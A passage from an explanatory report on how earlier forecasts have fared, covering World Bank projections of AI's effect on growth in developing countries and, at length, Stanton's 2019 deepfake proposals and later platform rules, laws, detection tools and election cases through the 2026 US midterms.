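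This gap mostly has different causes from the ones Weber and Stanton described. The World Bank's researchers think many developing countries are limited more by conditions at home than by conditions abroad. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. Skills also matter. In Kenya, an AI adviser for small businesses helped those that were already doing well but hurt weaker ones, whose owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business. These problems would remain even if rich countries shared all their chips and models.

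The Bank expects the gap in use to grow from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 by 2035 if AI spreads much as the internet did. In that scenario, use in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold. It cannot rise nearly that much in rich countries, where over 24% of people already use AI. The gap would therefore widen in percentage points but narrow as a ratio, and people could reasonably call this either divergence or catching up.

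The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The shares of jobs it could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2% and 18.7%. But the jobs at risk in poorer countries include some of the best available there. Call centres and other outsourced services employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. In South Asia, AI has already cut monthly job listings by about 20% in the most exposed white-collar occupations. Office work for foreign customers had looked like another way for poor countries to grow, but AI may limit that opportunity.

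No evidence yet shows that AI has reversed the Great Convergence, but projections in the World Bank report suggest that AI could slow it considerably. Without AI, potential growth in the 2020s would be 4.1% a year in developing countries and 1.2% in advanced economies. In the most optimistic scenario for AI, those rates rise to 4.9% and 3.6%. Developing countries would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. The difference per person would be smaller, with or without AI, because developing countries' populations are growing faster. The researchers stress that these estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that current patterns of AI use continue, so faster adoption in poorer countries would change the result.

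### Will those left behind attack the leaders?

Weber and Stanton's warning about attacks cannot yet be judged, because it depends on an income gap that AI has not clearly produced, and because a government that attacks a richer country usually has several motives. So far, governments worried about dependence have tended to seek security in other ways. Some have joined the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose members include the Philippines, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but few developing countries.

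Others are trying to build their own data centres, chips and models. The World Bank warns that this often fails to make them independent, because a local data centre still needs foreign hardware and software. It can also raise costs for everyone by splitting the global market. Small developing countries would suffer most because they cannot match the global market's scale at home, while large foreign companies could keep selling to each separate market.

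## What did Stanton want companies and governments to do about deepfakes?

Stanton wanted governments to define unacceptable uses of deepfakes, help social media companies warn one another about harmful ones, and pay for research into detecting them. Lawmakers have since acted against sexual deepfakes, but the US Constitution limits what they can do about political ones. Congress does not appear to have passed the information-sharing law she proposed, and detection is still unreliable.

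### What did she fear?

In January 2019 Stanton wrote that until recently only special effects experts could make realistic fake videos, but that now anyone with internet access and pictures of a person's face could make one, and online tutorials explained how. She thought deepfakes could incite political violence, sabotage elections and damage relations between countries. People could also use them for blackmail, or to crash a company's share price with false evidence against its leaders.

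Her main example was a video that a Belgian political party had posted on Facebook, in which Donald Trump appeared to criticise Belgium's position on climate change. The video was crude and fairly easy to dismiss, but hundreds of people posted angry comments about American interference.

Deepfakes could also do harm without fooling anyone. As people learn that video can be faked, someone caught behaving badly in a real recording can more plausibly call it a deepfake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend.

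Stanton wrote that nobody had yet used a deepfake to incite violence or disrupt an election, but that countries had a "shrinking window of opportunity" to prepare. She mentioned humiliation but not pornography, although 96% of deepfakes online put women's faces into pornography without their consent, according to *Facebook Announces Deepfakes Ban* (2020), a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

### Her three proposals

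Stanton wanted society to decide which uses of deepfake technology were acceptable, which would help social media companies police their platforms. She did not suggest where to draw the line, but she did not want to ban the technology, because it also had good uses, such as recreating the voices of people with ALS.

The Belgian video shows how hard that is. Stanton used it as an example of harm, but later that year, in his memo for Carnegie, Kadri cited it as valuable political speech because the party wanted to start a debate about climate change.

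She also suggested a "deepfakes information sharing act", modelled on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which legally protects companies that share information about cyber threats. A platform that found a malicious deepfake could then alert other platforms before it spread to them and alert news agencies before they reported it as real.

Stanton wrote that governments should, "at a minimum", fund research on detecting deepfakes. She described an arms race between software that makes deepfakes and software that finds them. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was already paying for such research, and she wanted the funding to continue or grow.

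### Carnegie's private meetings

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Carnegie brought together more than 100 experts from three dozen organisations for private meetings on synthetic and manipulated media. According to the introduction to the November 2019 collection by Stanton and colleagues, the meetings produced definitions of "inappropriate" election fakes and playbooks for how platforms should respond. The collection includes neither, so the four memos Carnegie commissioned to brief participants are the best public evidence of what they discussed.

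Kadri explained why American law would leave most decisions to the companies. A complete ban on synthetic and manipulated media would violate the First Amendment, which protects many false statements. Courts had already struck down most state laws that made it a crime to lie to influence an election. A politician could sue for defamation, but would have to prove that the maker knew the fake was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The maker might also be anonymous or live abroad, and a lawsuit could draw more attention to the fake.

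Suing the platform would rarely work either. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, with exceptions for federal criminal law and intellectual property. It also lets them remove whatever posts they choose. Kadri concluded that platforms would be "largely free to regulate digital falsifications however they wish".

Danks and Parker considered how companies should use that freedom. In their first memo they listed the interests of people who make, host, watch or appear in fakes, and of the wider community. A fake meant to influence the 2020 election would harm most of these interests, so they thought platforms should treat it as unethical, even if it was satire, unless someone could show otherwise. A clear label would make a fake easier to defend but would not always be enough, because people struggle to remember what was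 fiction.

In their second memo, Danks and Parker argued that a platform may remove a fake if it gives false information about someone, lacks that person's consent and is likely to cause them significant harm. A platform that can quickly restore posts may remove them when the likely harm is lower, because it can reverse a mistaken removal but not the damage a fake has done. They considered labels generally acceptable if the people applying them had no political or financial conflict of interest. They also supported teaching users to recognise fakes, but thought platforms should do most of the work of protecting them.

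### Which responses work?

Metzger looked for evidence on how to stop people from seeing fakes and how to stop them from believing the ones they see. Because researchers had studied few responses to deepfakes, she relied mostly on work on other kinds of misinformation.

Removing a fake from one platform prevents people from seeing it there, but they may still find it on another or in the news. This happened in May 2019 with a manipulated video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Facebook downranked the video, so its algorithm showed it less often. The company claimed that downranking cuts a post's spread by about 80%, but Metzger cited no independent test of that figure. She also described a study of WhatsApp's limit on how often users could forward a message. The limit could slow the spread of content tenfold, but the most viral messages still reached everyone in the network.

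Metzger reported two experiments by Jigsaw, a Google unit, on whether viewers believe synthetic videos. About 70% of people correctly identified a synthetic video as fabricated when they had to click through a warning page before watching it, compared with about 50% when the notice was inside the video. People were also much more likely to identify a video as "fabricated" than as "fake".

These figures come from a private message that Jigsaw sent in January 2020, two months after the collection was published, so Carnegie must have revised the text after publication. Metzger did not say how many people spotted the fake without a warning, so her figures can't show how much the warnings helped. She also did not say whether the warnings made people doubt real videos, which would add to the liar's dividend.

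She also described a study by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick that tested how viewers responded to a deepfake of Barack Obama. Debunking the deepfake within the video made viewers less uncertain, but about 16% seemed to believe what the fake Obama had said, with or without the correction.

Metzger thought downranking was one of the more effective responses, but Danks and Parker opposed it by default. They argued that platforms should remove seriously harmful fakes or limit how users share them. If a fake was not harmful enough for either measure, the platform should usually leave its ranking unchanged. They thought few fakes warranted downranking instead, and that platforms would struggle to identify the ones that did.

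Metzger was asking which measures work, while Danks and Parker were asking which are ethical, so both views could be correct. But Danks and Parker's case against downranking is weak. They admitted that the line between downranking and limits on sharing is "fuzzy", and wrote elsewhere in the memo that measures short of removal may suit difficult cases. Downranking is also useful while a fact-checker is still deciding whether a video is false.

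Two other Carnegie authors, Charlet and Citron, had said in *Campaigns Must Prepare for Deepfakes* (2019) that platforms should remove, block, demonetise or reduce the visibility of fake videos of candidates.

### Did the meetings influence platform rules?

The introduction to the November collection says that the definitions from the meetings "have informed platform content moderation policies". Facebook and Twitter announced new rules in early 2020, but their rules were very different.

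Facebook's *Helping to Protect the US 2020 Election* (2020) explains that the company would remove a video made with AI if it would probably mislead people into thinking someone had said words they had not. The rule exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to leave out words or change their order. It would not have covered the Pelosi video, which was made without AI, or a silent deepfake of a candidate taking a bribe. Facebook could still rank such videos lower and add warnings if fact-checkers rated them false.

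Twitter's rule covered fakes made with or without AI. Roth and Achuthan wrote on the company's blog that Twitter would consider whether media was significantly altered or fabricated, whether it was shared deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. Yoel Roth, who ran site integrity, said the aim was "to look at the outcome, not how it was achieved", as Paul (2020) reported for Reuters. He said Twitter would generally put a warning label on the Pelosi video.

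Twitter's rule is closer to the advice of Danks and Parker, who also cared more about harm than about how a fake was made, but that does not show that they influenced it. Roth and Achuthan credited a public consultation that drew more than 6,500 responses, along with academic and civil society experts they did not name. Bickert told Congress in *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020) that Facebook had consulted more than 50 experts, but she did not name them either.

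Neither Bickert nor the Twitter post mentioned Carnegie, and no account from outside Carnegie appears to confirm its claim. Some influence is plausible, because platform representatives attended the meetings. But the two companies' rules differed too much for both to have simply adopted the same definitions.

Media Matters, a campaign group, called the policies of Facebook's parent company, Meta, narrow and inconsistently enforced. In January 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions on posts, agreed that Meta should leave up a realistic altered video that was likely to deceive people during a major public event, but said the company should have added a "High-Risk" label. The Board also asked Meta to publish its criteria for labels, because the most detailed information about them was in the Board's own decisions.

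### Have governments defined unacceptable uses?

Governments have made the most progress on sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, which limits the freedom that Kadri described. An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, began to apply in December 2026, as the European Commission announced that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Consent is a fairly clear test for sexual deepfakes, but there is no equivalent for political fakes, because people may criticise or mock a politician without permission.

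Political deepfakes remain much harder to regulate in the United States. Montana required disclosures on deepfake campaign material, but a judge restricted enforcement of the law in September 2026 (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). The judge found that the law's restrictions probably violated the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*).

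Lutey (2026) explained in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the ruling protects a former legislator and a political action committee. It is a preliminary decision about one state's law, but it fits Kadri's warning and suggests that even requiring disclosure of a fake, which is much milder than a ban, can raise constitutional problems.

### Do companies warn each other?

Google, Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and others were already sharing information when Stanton proposed her law, and met regularly with federal agencies to discuss misinformation. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Marketplace's *We've got bigger problems in November than foreign disinformation* (2020) that these meetings had begun in summer 2018, but that some important companies were missing. He thought platforms would find it much harder to act against domestic disinformation than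 against foreign interference, because political parties exist to coordinate and spread messages.

A sharing law would not solve that problem. It could help one platform warn another about a video, but the second would still have to decide what to do. Bickert supported common standards partly because a fake can move from a strict platform to a more lenient one.

Sharing may work better against fraud. In a later Carnegie paper, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, Bateman (2020) recommended it to banks and other financial firms. He noted that governments have more legal tools against financial crime, and that people are more likely to agree on what is true in finance than in politics.

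Stanton wanted news agencies to get early warnings so that they would not publish fabricated stories, and a recent case shows why. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives had used ChatGPT to write articles, not to make deepfakes, but legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories.

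### How well does detection work?

Stanton told readers to look for unnatural breathing, pulse or blinking. People usually blink more when they talk, and early deepfakes did not reproduce this pattern. That advice is now out of date, and normal blinking is not evidence that a video is real.

Companies as well as governments funded detection research. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge had $10 million in grants, and the Partnership on AI helped oversee it. But a tool that works on one kind of fake may fail on another. An early OpenAI detector identified 98.8% of images from the company's own DALL-E 3 model but did worse on those from rival models, according to Platformer's *Inside OpenAI's new plan for fighting deepfakes*.

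General-purpose chatbots are poor at detecting deepfakes. Ahmed described tests that the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, with follow-up tests in October. The chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Specialist tools may do better, but a voter who wants to check a suspicious video may well ask a chatbot.

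Another approach is to record where a file came from, so that people can check its origin instead of looking for signs of forgery. Stanton praised an EU strategy for emphasising this kind of information, known as provenance. OpenAI and other companies now support C2PA, a technical standard for attaching provenance information to files, but a screenshot can remove the record, so a missing record doesn't show that an image is fake. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* describes a December 2024 meeting at which experts were still working out a research agenda for provenance and authentication.

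The Carnegie Endowment's advice has moved away from technical solutions. Gavin Wilde, writing for Carnegie in June 2025, recommended better "institutional, rather than digital, backstops".

### Have deepfakes disrupted elections?

Synthetic media had very little impact on the 2020 US election, as Raterink (2021) wrote in *Assessing the risks of language model "deepfakes" to democracy*. Perhaps the only notable case was a disinformation campaign against Joe Biden's son Hunter, which used a fake persona with an AI-generated profile picture.

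The number of deepfakes online grew tenfold between 2022 and 2023, according to CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*. But the worst predictions for the 2024 elections did not come true. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases of deepfake election disinformation across 50 countries, or about four per country. A separate review of 78 political uses of AI found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Meta found that AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified.

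These counts can miss fakes that spread in private messages, and a single well-timed fake could matter more than hundreds of others. Still, the counts are far from the "tech-enabled Armageddon" predicted in one forecast quoted in *Don't Panic Yet*, a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Campaigns used AI much more openly in the 2026 US midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-generated material, most of which had no disclosure for viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). This figure is not comparable with the 215 cases from 2024, because an ad can use AI without deceiving anyone.

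In 2019, Charlet and Citron urged candidates to promise not to use fakes, arguing that every candidate had more to lose than to gain from them, but many campaigns evidently disagreed. Stanton's proposals for alerts and better detection are less useful against an ad whose sponsor is known. The main question then is whether the law can require a label or forbid the ad. No federal law regulates the use of AI in politics.

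Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that nobody yet knew in late October how the ads would affect voters. Experts also feared that voters would start to doubt real recordings, Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*. That was Stanton's worry about the liar's dividend. To tell whether it has come true, researchers would need to know how often people dismiss genuine recordings as fake, not just how many deepfakes there are.
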